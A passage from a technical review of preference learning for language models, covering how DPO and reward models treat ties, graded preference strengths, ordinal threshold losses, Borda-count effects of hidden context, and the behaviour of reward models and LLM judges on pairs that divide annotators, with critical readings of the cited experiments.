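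The summarization results favour the variants at every small KL divergence that allows a close comparison. At a KL divergence of about 4, DPO-RK won 61.7% and ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 57.8%. At about 10, DPO-D won 67.2% and ordinary DPO won 63.7%. But each win rate comes from only 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points, so no single gap is convincing. Chen and colleagues also ran each setting with the same random seed, and some results vary erratically. On Chinese, the KL divergence of DPO-D was 17, 20, 27 and 15 as β rose from 0.4 to 0.7, although a larger β should keep the model closer to the reference.

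The Chinese comparison is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues stopped at β = 1.55, so the models trained only on clear pairs never had a KL divergence below 29. At that divergence the methods scored about the same, with 67.1 for ordinary DPO and 66.9 for DPO-RK. A larger β might have given ordinary DPO the same score with a lower divergence.

On French, tied pairs did almost no harm to ordinary DPO. The best BLEURT scores of all four methods lay between 76.4 and 76.6. Other measures favoured ordinary DPO, including BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference:

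| Training, French | β | KL divergence | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 1.5 | 10.7 | 76.5 | 38.9 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 1.2 | 8.5 | 76.4 | 39.1 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 0.7 | 10.9 | 76.5 | 31.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 1.0 | 10.3 | 76.6 | 37.8 |

The DPO-RK translations in this table were 20% longer than the references, so length rather than quality may have raised their BLEURT scores here too. The French dataset is small, and it doesn't support a general claim that the variants are better.

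### Recognising ties

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could tell tied pairs from clear ones. They made 3,980 pairs of each kind from Chinese sentences that the models had not seen, and called a pair a tie when the formula gave a tie the highest probability. With their settings, this amounts to a cutoff on the margin: the Rao–Kupper formula calls a pair tied if its margin is below 0.85 in either direction, and Davidson's if it is below 1.39. The accuracies at β = 0.1 were:

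| Training | Formula used to classify | Overall | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao–Kupper | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao–Kupper | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | Rao–Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
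| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Half the pairs were ties, so a classifier that gave every pair the same label would score about 50%. The task was also easier than with real annotations, because the clear pairs were the best and worst of 32 translations, with nothing in between. Accuracy fell at larger values of β, to 58.5% for DPO-RK at β = 1.

The models trained only on clear pairs did poorly because they gave large margins to nearly everything. On tied pairs at β = 0.1, the margins had these standard deviations:

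| Training | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 2.0 |

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a margin of 13.2 into a preference probability of more than 99.999%. A model that has never trained on a tie can therefore assign near-certain probability to one of two translations being preferred, even when BLEURT rates them the same. Developers who drop ties can't take a large DPO margin as evidence that people would clearly prefer one response.

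### DPO-D and half-win labels

At ν = 1, the value that Chen and colleagues used, Davidson's formula simplifies to

P(A) = σ(d/2)²

P(tie) = 2 × σ(d/2) × σ(−d/2)

It is as if the annotator made two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each with half the margin, and declared a tie when they contradicted each other. The losses are

loss for a win = −2 log σ(d/2)

loss for a tie = −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) − log 2

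The constant, log 2, has no effect on training. Without it, these are exactly twice the losses of ordinary DPO with half-win labels and half the β. Doubling a loss makes almost no difference with the optimizer Chen and colleagues used, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient.

The comparison between ordinary DPO and DPO-D therefore tested two ways of labeling the same tied pairs. Ordinary DPO arbitrarily labeled one response the winner, while DPO-D in effect gave each response half a win. The difference in β can't explain the result on Chinese, because Chen and colleagues tried ordinary DPO with β from 0.1 to 1 and never got above 66.6 with tied pairs. A developer who wants to keep ties could probably get the same benefit by labeling them 0.5, without a new formula.

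As with Arena's votes, a formula with a fixed ν can't distinguish pair P (100 ties) from pair Q (50 votes for each response). Davidson's loss for a tie is the average of the losses for a win by A and a win by B, apart from a constant, so the 100 ties on P and the 100 votes on Q give DPO-D identical gradients. In DPO-RK, a tie counts as a full win for each side, so the gradient moving the margin towards zero is twice as large for P as for Q, but both margins still end up at zero.

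### How forced choices shrink margins

As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues prove that forced choices shrink margins if ties follow the Rao–Kupper formula and annotators who would have declared a tie pick at random. The share of votes for response A is then

p = P(A) + ½ P(tie)

and the Bradley–Terry margin fitted to those votes is log(p / (1 − p)).

This explains the earlier figure of 0.77 for a true margin of 1. With θ = 3 (θ is Liu and colleagues' name for the Rao–Kupper ν), 47.5% of annotators prefer A and 41.5% see a tie. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 68.3% of the forced choices, and log(68.3 / 31.7) is 0.77.

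In general, the fitted margin is

d + log [(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted margin is too close to zero. The error can't exceed log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.51 for θ = 3.

| True margin | Fitted margin | Understated by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.61 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.51 | 12% |

If every margin shrank by the same percentage, developers could compensate by choosing a smaller β. They can't fully compensate when the margins for weak preferences shrink by a larger percentage than those for strong ones, but the difference is modest for θ = 3.

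### Do annotators choose at random?

The random-choice assumption conflicts with Rao and Kupper's account, in which people declare a tie when their impression of the difference is too faint. An annotator forced to choose could still follow that impression. The probability of choosing A would then be σ(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted margin would be correct.

Annotators may also fall back on a habit. The next table keeps the true margin of 1 and θ = 3, and changes only what the annotators do when they would rather declare a tie:

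| Behaviour when forced to choose | Fitted margin |
|---|---|
| Follow the faint impression | 1.00 |
| Pick at random | 0.77 |
| Pick the longer response 80% of the time, when the better one is longer | 1.44 |
| Pick the longer response 80% of the time, when the better one is shorter | 0.23 |

A habit of favoring the longer response does more harm than choosing at random, because it can increase one margin and reduce another almost to zero. If the two responses are equally good, this habit gives the longer one a margin of 0.62.

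In the Llama 2 data mentioned earlier, annotators had to choose a response even when they marked the difference as negligible or said they were unsure. Meta's reward model agreed with 54.7% of the choices in those cases, compared with the 50% expected if annotators chose at random. Their choices therefore don't seem entirely random, but the figure doesn't show whether they were following a faint impression or a habit.

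### Correcting for missing ties

Liu and colleagues propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, the developer works out which true margin would produce the model's current margin, and subtracts the difference between the two before calculating the loss. On Anthropic's data, the correction raised the test accuracy of a very small model from 53.3% to as much as 60.4%, with θ = 5. All four reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have had only 240 pairs, which would give each figure a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

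The procedure as written also seems to correct the margin in the wrong direction. In the example with a true margin of 1, the loss is lowest when the adjusted margin is 0.77. The model's own margin is then 0.58, which is even further from 1. The code may differ from the written description, but the better accuracy is not good evidence that the correction recovers true margins.

With a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version won 55.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. These figures leave out ties and cases where the judge refused to answer.

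### Ties labelled by language models

Liu and colleagues also wanted to train on actual ties. They could not afford human annotation, so they used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to label whether the two responses in each of Anthropic's pairs were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 (0.5%) as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (2.2%). Both rates are far below the 10% to 40% of ties in most of the human votes described earlier. The fourfold difference between the two models suggests that the labels depend heavily on which model is used.

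They then trained models on data with different shares of tied pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version with the Rao–Kupper formula and θ = 5. One language model labelled the ties and the other judged the results. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won well over half the time when all the training pairs were ties.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that ties improve training, but the gradients suggest another explanation. In the Rao–Kupper version, a tied pair has zero gradient when its margin is zero, and every margin is zero at the start if training begins from the reference model, as is usual for DPO. A model trained only on ties would therefore never change. The winning model would then be the original one, and it beat a model that ordinary DPO had trained on arbitrary winners. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that treating ties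 as wins does harm, but it doesn't show that a model learns anything useful from ties.

### Human-declared ties and newer experiments

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset had annotated ties, although visitors to Chatbot Arena had already declared hundreds of thousands of ties. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained the same current language model on human votes in three ways: once without the ties, once with each tie labeled as half a win for each response, and once with a formula for ties.

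The closest results with human judgments conflict on whether dropping ties helps. Ali and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity slightly less when they dropped neutral ratings before training, though the difference was only marginally significant. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties made Arena's ratings slightly better at predicting votes, but they were rating models, not training them.

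A more direct test of leaving ties out comes from outside language. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, train world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. A program took the place of the annotator and preferred whichever predicted step was closer to the true one. It declared a tie when both had the same error, so these ties are always correct. Bhamidipaty and colleagues either dropped them or gave them the label 0.5. They tested this with two ways of choosing what to compare: at random, or with a focus on situations where the model was uncertain. The table gives the average prediction error over five runs, and lower is better:

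| Game | Random, ties dropped | Random, ties kept | Focused, ties dropped | Focused, ties kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | 0.115 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.085 |

They found no consistent pattern in whether keeping ties helped. The largest difference relative to the size of the error was for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where keeping ties helped with random comparisons but slightly hurt with focused ones. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

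This result is compatible with the translation experiments. Chen and colleagues found that performance on Chinese fell when ordinary DPO treated ties as wins, but not when DPO-D in effect labeled them as half-wins. Bhamidipaty and colleagues never picked an arbitrary winner for a tie, so they compared only the two treatments we would expect to be fairly harmless.

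## Graded ratings: learning from "slightly better"

Many preference datasets have no ties but record how strong each preference was. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores these grades and pushes two scores apart just as hard for "slightly better" as for "much better". Using the grades could keep the scores of nearly equal responses close together, although people often change their weak preferences when asked to compare the same responses again.

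### Three adjustments to the loss

Developers have mostly used grades by adjusting the Bradley–Terry loss, with values that they choose by hand. In each version below, d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other:

- **Margin:** −log σ(d − m). For Llama 2, Meta tried m = 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".
- **Weight:** −w log σ(d). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, set w to 3, 2 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better".
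- **Soft label:** −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, used p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the same four grades as Llama 2.

The table shows each loss applied to a "slightly better" pair. As in the section on DPO, "push" means how strongly the loss raises or lowers the margin.

| Loss | Setting | Loss at d = 0.5 | Push at d = 0.5 | Push at d = 2 |
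|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | – | 0.47 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Margin | m = 1 | 0.97 | +0.62 | +0.27 |
| Weight | w = 1 | 0.47 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Soft label | p = 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.13 | −0.13 |

The margin loss widens the gap between the two scores faster than plain Bradley–Terry, even for a slight preference. The weighted loss is the same as plain Bradley–Terry for a slight preference, but it counts a "much better" pair three times. Both losses keep widening the gap indefinitely. With the soft label, the gap stops widening at d = log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, and the loss pulls the scores back together if the gap is larger. For Apple's other grades, the stopping points are 0.62, 1.73 and 2.94.

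A soft label therefore suits a slight preference best, but it can make a slight preference look like a divided vote. If four annotators all call A slightly better, the average label is 0.75 and the best margin is 1.10. If three call A significantly better and one calls B significantly better, the average is 0.725 and the best margin is 0.97. The term "soft label" is also ambiguous. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses it to mean an estimate of the probability that people prefer a response, for example from the share of votes, rather than a value assigned to a grade.

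Published comparisons don't agree on which adjustment works best. Gunter and colleagues found that soft labels beat Llama 2's margins, but gave no figures. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels did not help a reward model separate similar responses in ambiguous data, while a margin helped slightly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better response higher. Plain Bradley–Terry and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. This 1.2-point difference is small, given a standard error of at least half a point on each score.

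### Grades separated by thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these adjustments don't model how people choose a grade. They propose a model based on a standard statistical method for ordered categories. As in the Rao–Kupper model, the annotator has a noisy impression of the difference, but several thresholds divide the impressions into grades. Training estimates the thresholds along with the scores.

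In the symmetric version, with thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃, the probabilities are

P(A slightly better) = σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂)

P(A better) = σ(d − t₂) − σ(d − t₃)

P(A much better) = σ(d − t₃)

P(about equal) = 1 − σ(d − t₁) − σ(−d − t₁)

The grades in favour of B follow the same formulas with −d in place of d. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the annotators gave. With invented thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the formulas predict:

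| Margin d | B much better | B better | B slightly better | About equal | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 26.9% |

For a pair graded "A slightly better", training moves d towards 1, halfway between the first two thresholds. The top grade has no upper threshold, so training keeps increasing d. The loss for that grade, −log σ(d − t₃), is Llama 2's margin loss with the margin t₃ learned from the data.

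If annotators can only choose A, B or a tie, a single threshold remains and the formulas reduce to the Rao–Kupper model. The graded version has the same limitation as that model. It assigns a margin of zero both to a pair that everyone finds equal and to a pair that splits annotators evenly between "A much better" and "B much better".

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Without a further constraint, training may never settle on final values for the scores and thresholds. Suppose a pair graded "slightly better" has d = 1, between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, so the model gives that grade a probability of 24%. Multiplying the scores and thresholds by ten makes d = 10 and the thresholds 5 and 15, which raises the probability to 99%. The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.01, although no ranking has changed.

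Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair between the right thresholds, larger margins and thresholds can always reduce the loss further. They therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. In their experiments, the thresholds settled with the penalty but kept growing without it. Their datasets have only one combined grade per pair, which a large model can memorise. Contradictory grades for the same pair would also have limited the growth, because no single margin can fit them all.

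### The middle grade contained no ties

Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 and its successor, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The HelpSteer2 data that Afsharrad and colleagues used were direct comparisons, which Nvidia published after the separate scores described earlier. In both datasets, annotators chose from six grades, ranging from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They could also reject both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look for small differences.

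The middle grade, 0, comes from combining votes. From the three to five votes on each pair, Nvidia kept the three that were most alike, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. This is what happens to some possible sets of votes, with negative numbers favouring response 1:

| Votes | Votes kept | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|
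| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| −3, −3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | None; Nvidia drops the pair |

With three votes kept, a grade of 0 always means that two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. These pairs make up 22% of HelpSteer2's comparisons. Nvidia excluded them from its own training, leaving 7,118 pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues apparently kept them, since their training and test sets total 9,125 pairs, the same as the full dataset with zeros included. If so, their model learned "about equal" only from pairs on which annotators had mildly disagreed.

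Many of these pairs may still be real ties. Annotators who see no difference but have to choose would probably rate one response "slightly better" at random. Three such annotators split two to one 75% of the time, which gives a 0. With five, at least three must agree, so the pair always gets a slight preference. The third row of the table shows a more serious problem, where a pair that strongly divides five people becomes a unanimous "much better". Keeping the most similar votes and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised HelpSteer2's weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843.

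### Accuracy

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
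| Asymmetric thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Symmetric thresholds had the best average on both tests and the best score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but their lead over the best hand-set loss in each comparison averaged only 0.2 points. A developer who can try all three adjustments would gain little from thresholds, except that they wouldn't have to set a value for each grade. Each score comes from a single random seed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues no longer consider RewardBench a fair test, partly because some correct answers in its mathematics tasks have a distinctive format that a model could learn to recognise.

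The threshold model also predicts the grade itself. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and was within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. In HelpSteer2, 55% of pairs have a grade of −1, 0 or 1, so always answering "about equal" would already be within one grade about 55% of the time, compared with the model's 72.5%.

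Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models they had already trained with the hand-set losses. The best of these was within one grade only 48.7% of the time on the test set, worse than always answering "about equal". They conclude that a model has to learn the thresholds and the scores together. But they fitted the thresholds to margins on the training pairs, and these margins can be greatly exaggerated if the model has memorised the pairs. The margin-trained model was within one grade on 77.8% of its training pairs. Fitting the thresholds to new pairs would be a fairer comparison.

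### Size of the errors

Their most striking result is that symmetric thresholds cut the average size of a reward model's errors by 87%. On RewardBench, a model trained with plain Bradley–Terry scored the worse response higher 433 times, by 3.83 points on average. With symmetric thresholds, this happened 282 times, by 0.50 points on average. The size of these errors matters for reinforcement learning because a language model can learn bad habits from a large reward for a bad response.

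However, these models' reward scores have no common unit. Dividing every Bradley–Terry score by 7.6 would reduce that model's average error by the same 87% without changing any ranking. The penalty on the thresholds also keeps all the scores small, whether they are right or wrong. To tell whether the threshold model is less confident when it is wrong, one would need to compare the size of each model's errors with its typical margin on pairs it ranks correctly. The fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on the unit, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. Making 282 errors means an accuracy of 91%, yet the same kind of model scored below 90% in three of RewardBench's four categories.

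### People who use the scale differently

The thresholds could show how large a difference people need before they call a response "better" rather than "slightly better", but Afsharrad and colleagues publish the values only in charts. Their main conclusion is that symmetric thresholds work better than asymmetric ones, which they take as evidence that people grade preferences for either response in the same way. But the asymmetric version has only three extra numbers to estimate and could have learned symmetric thresholds if those fitted best, so the difference in accuracy may come from chance variation in training. HelpSteer2's grades are also slightly lopsided, with 41.6% of pairs favouring the second response and 36.5% the first.

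A bigger problem is that the model assumes all annotators share the same thresholds. Suppose a cautious annotator has thresholds of 1, 3 and 6, and a bold one has thresholds of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5. When the margin is 1, the cautious annotator says "much better" 0.7% of the time and the bold one 38% of the time. A "slightly better" suggests a margin of about 2 if it comes from the cautious annotator and about 0.5 if it comes from the bold one, but the model treats both judgments as the same evidence.

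HelpSteer3 provides some evidence that different groups of annotators use grades differently. Annotators from Scale AI, who compared responses to general, science and programming questions, most often gave grades around −2 and 2. Those from a company called Translated, who handled the multilingual questions, mostly gave grades around 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

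Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI's annotators also graded HelpSteer2, where the grades cluster around 0. The multilingual and programming prompts both came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, but the response pairs for the programming prompts received strong grades. Measuring how people use the scale would require annotators from both companies to grade the same pairs.

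Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades in the HelpSteer2 training data one step up or down, which they describe as a model of annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. Even when they moved every grade, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. But they chose the direction at random for each pair, so the errors weren't consistent and could largely cancel out. Moving a grade by one step also can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B, because "about equal" lies between them. The test therefore shows that a reward model can learn to rank responses well from imprecise grades, but it doesn't show that shared thresholds suit people who use the scale differently.

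Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones lowered accuracy to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Accuracy on these tests seems to depend much more on which response people preferred than on the exact grade.

A model could instead estimate thresholds for each annotator and pull them towards the average, as HUMAINE does with its group adjustments. That requires individual grades with annotator identifiers, but these experiments have only combined grades without identifiers.

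### A range of ratings for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to individual responses rather than to the preference between them. Its reward model assigns each response a probability for every rating on a scale. The probability of preferring response A to response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is strictly higher than one drawn independently for B.

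This can represent a difference that a single margin can't. On a scale from 1 to 5, two responses that everyone finds average would both always get a 3, while two responses that divide people could each get a 1 half the time and a 5 half the time. But drawing the ratings independently would make the two divisive responses tie half the time, even if everyone who loves one hates the other and so nobody would rate them the same.

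The paper argues that the model can therefore capture disagreement between annotators. But a wide range of ratings is also supposed to show that the model is uncertain, so the range alone doesn't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. The training data is also a problem, because the basic loss uses only a chosen and a rejected response, and it becomes infinite if the model gives both the same rating with certainty. When annotators have to pick one response, their choices can be split because they disagree or because they have no preference. The basic loss therefore doesn't train the model to give equally good responses equal ratings.

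An additional training step uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual responses to tie the ratings to absolute quality. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 87.8% on RewardBench, higher than any of Afsharrad and colleagues' averages. However, the base models and training data differ, and RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better response.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model on the share of annotators who prefer each response. The model predicts an average reward and a variance for each response, but vote shares alone can't determine both. If 70% of people prefer A, the average rewards could be close together with little variation, or far apart with a lot of variation. The method therefore also needs rough quality labels for individual responses, which can come from human annotators, a language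 model or another reward model.

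## Reward models and LLM judges on pairs that divide people

The share of people who prefer a response doesn't show how much they prefer it. On disputed pairs, the strength of people's preferences can change which response ought to win. A reward model that gives each response one score has to favour one response or score the two equally, and an LLM judge that answers "A", "B" or "tie" is just as limited.

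### What one score learns from people who differ

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A, 40% strongly prefer response B, and we could measure how much each person values each response on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

B has a much higher average, but the training data contains only votes. With 60% of the votes for A, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. The votes would be the same if the 60% cared a great deal and the 40% hardly at all.

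*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of information they depend on.

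The averages in the table assume that 0.9 means the same for everyone, which can't be confirmed from votes. The higher average also isn't always the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their general result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. If data is unlimited, the model is flexible enough to fit any scores, and pairs of responses are drawn at random, then the fitted scores rank responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who would prefer it to another response, averaged over all the responses. The result includes the half-win convention, which counts an indifferent person as half a vote for each side.

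With only two responses, Borda count is the same as majority rule. With three, it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The counts include a comparison of each response with itself, which scores one half. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes puts B ahead of A by 0.31, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B, but only 40% do. If nobody had compared C with the others, A would have come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

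Borda count also explains why DPO ranked the medium summary first in the earlier example despite its low average. The medium summary beat each of the other two in two-thirds of comparisons.

Annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences under this rule. If the 60% in the table claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C, and A would come first. This would be hard to arrange because annotators usually see one pair at a time and don't know how others will vote.

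Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove, as do Shirali and colleagues, that the ranking by average value can't always be recovered from anonymous votes.

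### Reward margins on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. They compared the models' margins on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly, from the combined labels. It gave the two responses in a pair the following average difference in score:

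| Type of pair | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 |
| Disputed | 1.22 |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 |

The score difference on the most divisive pairs was 85% of the difference on pairs where people agreed on a preference. The difference on ties was smaller but still far from zero, partly because Zhang and colleagues always subtracted the lower score from the higher one, so random errors in either direction counted as a positive difference.

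They also tested whether a small margin could identify a disputed pair. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The margins of ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. These models included two large published ones, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion).

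Most of these values are consistent with guessing. If about 11% of the 500 MultiPref pairs were strongly disputed, the standard error is about 0.04, so Nemotron's 0.40 is low enough to suggest a real tendency in the wrong direction. Treating large margins as a sign of dispute would have raised its score to 0.60. Agreed ties have the smallest margins, so they could produce this pattern if they were counted as undisputed.

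### Why divided pairs get large margins

An evenly divided vote should give a margin of zero, as on pair Q, but many disputed pairs are not evenly divided. A pair with three votes for A and one for B can count as disputed, and the Bradley–Terry loss for those votes is lowest when the probability of preferring A is 75%. On agreed preferences in MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on every label gave the response it scored higher an average probability of only 67%. A three-to-one pair can therefore have as large a margin as a typical agreed one. Majority labels widen the margin further because they record a three-to-one vote only as a win for A.

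Even a pair that divides people equally can get a large margin if the model has not trained on it. Suppose a reward model's only feature is which response is longer. On half the training pairs, everyone prefers the longer response, and on the other half people are evenly divided. The longer response gets 75% of all votes, so the loss is lowest when every pair has a margin of 1.10. To give the divided pairs a margin of zero, the model would have to distinguish them from the others using their text.

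Responses in disputed pairs may also differ more than those in tied pairs, which may be near-copies. For example, people can disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one. If a reward model's margins grow with the difference between responses, they would distinguish ties from other pairs, but not pairs that divide people from pairs where people agree on the better response. This explanation fits the results for HelpSteer2, although Zhang and colleagues don't test it.

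### LLM judges on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also gave the pairs to an LLM judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark related to Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often it named a winner:

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |
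| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

In MultiPref, the judge named a winner equally often whether or not people agreed. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often on disputed pairs overall, but as often on the most divisive pairs as on those where people agreed. It declared more ties on pairs that people found equal, so, like the reward models, it distinguished ties from preferences better than it distinguished disputes from agreement.

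Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when people are likely to disagree. However, a pair that splits people three to one still has a majority winner, and many benchmarks measure how well judges predict that winner. Calling the pair a tie would also give it the same verdict as a pair that everyone finds equal. A fourth verdict, such as "people would disagree", would distinguish the two.

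Decisive verdicts do more harm if they always favour the same policy. When annotators disagreed about whether a MultiPref response should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, those that recommended professional help won 77% of the time, and those that plainly stated they could not comply won 22%. On ambiguous prompts from another dataset, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. A developer with good reasons to prefer plain refusals or clarifying questions would therefore get lower scores for their model.

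Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. By their own reading, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant response in all 21. In another six, one response asked for clarification, and that response lost in five. They didn't read a sample of the other prompts, so it is unclear how much more common these problems are among the 50 than in the rest of the benchmark. Removing the prompts would also stop the benchmark from testing how models handle divisive requests.

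### Predicting a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a range of values for each response instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues developed a version that uses ties and grades:

1. For each response, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An annotator's personal reward for the response comes from a normal distribution with these values.
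2. The difference between an annotator's rewards for A and B then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for people judging similar responses alike. During training, it is the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.
3. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference for A. The same cutoffs with a minus sign apply to B.
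4. Training makes the predicted share of each answer match the annotators' actual answers as closely as possible.

Three invented pairs show what the model can express:

| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
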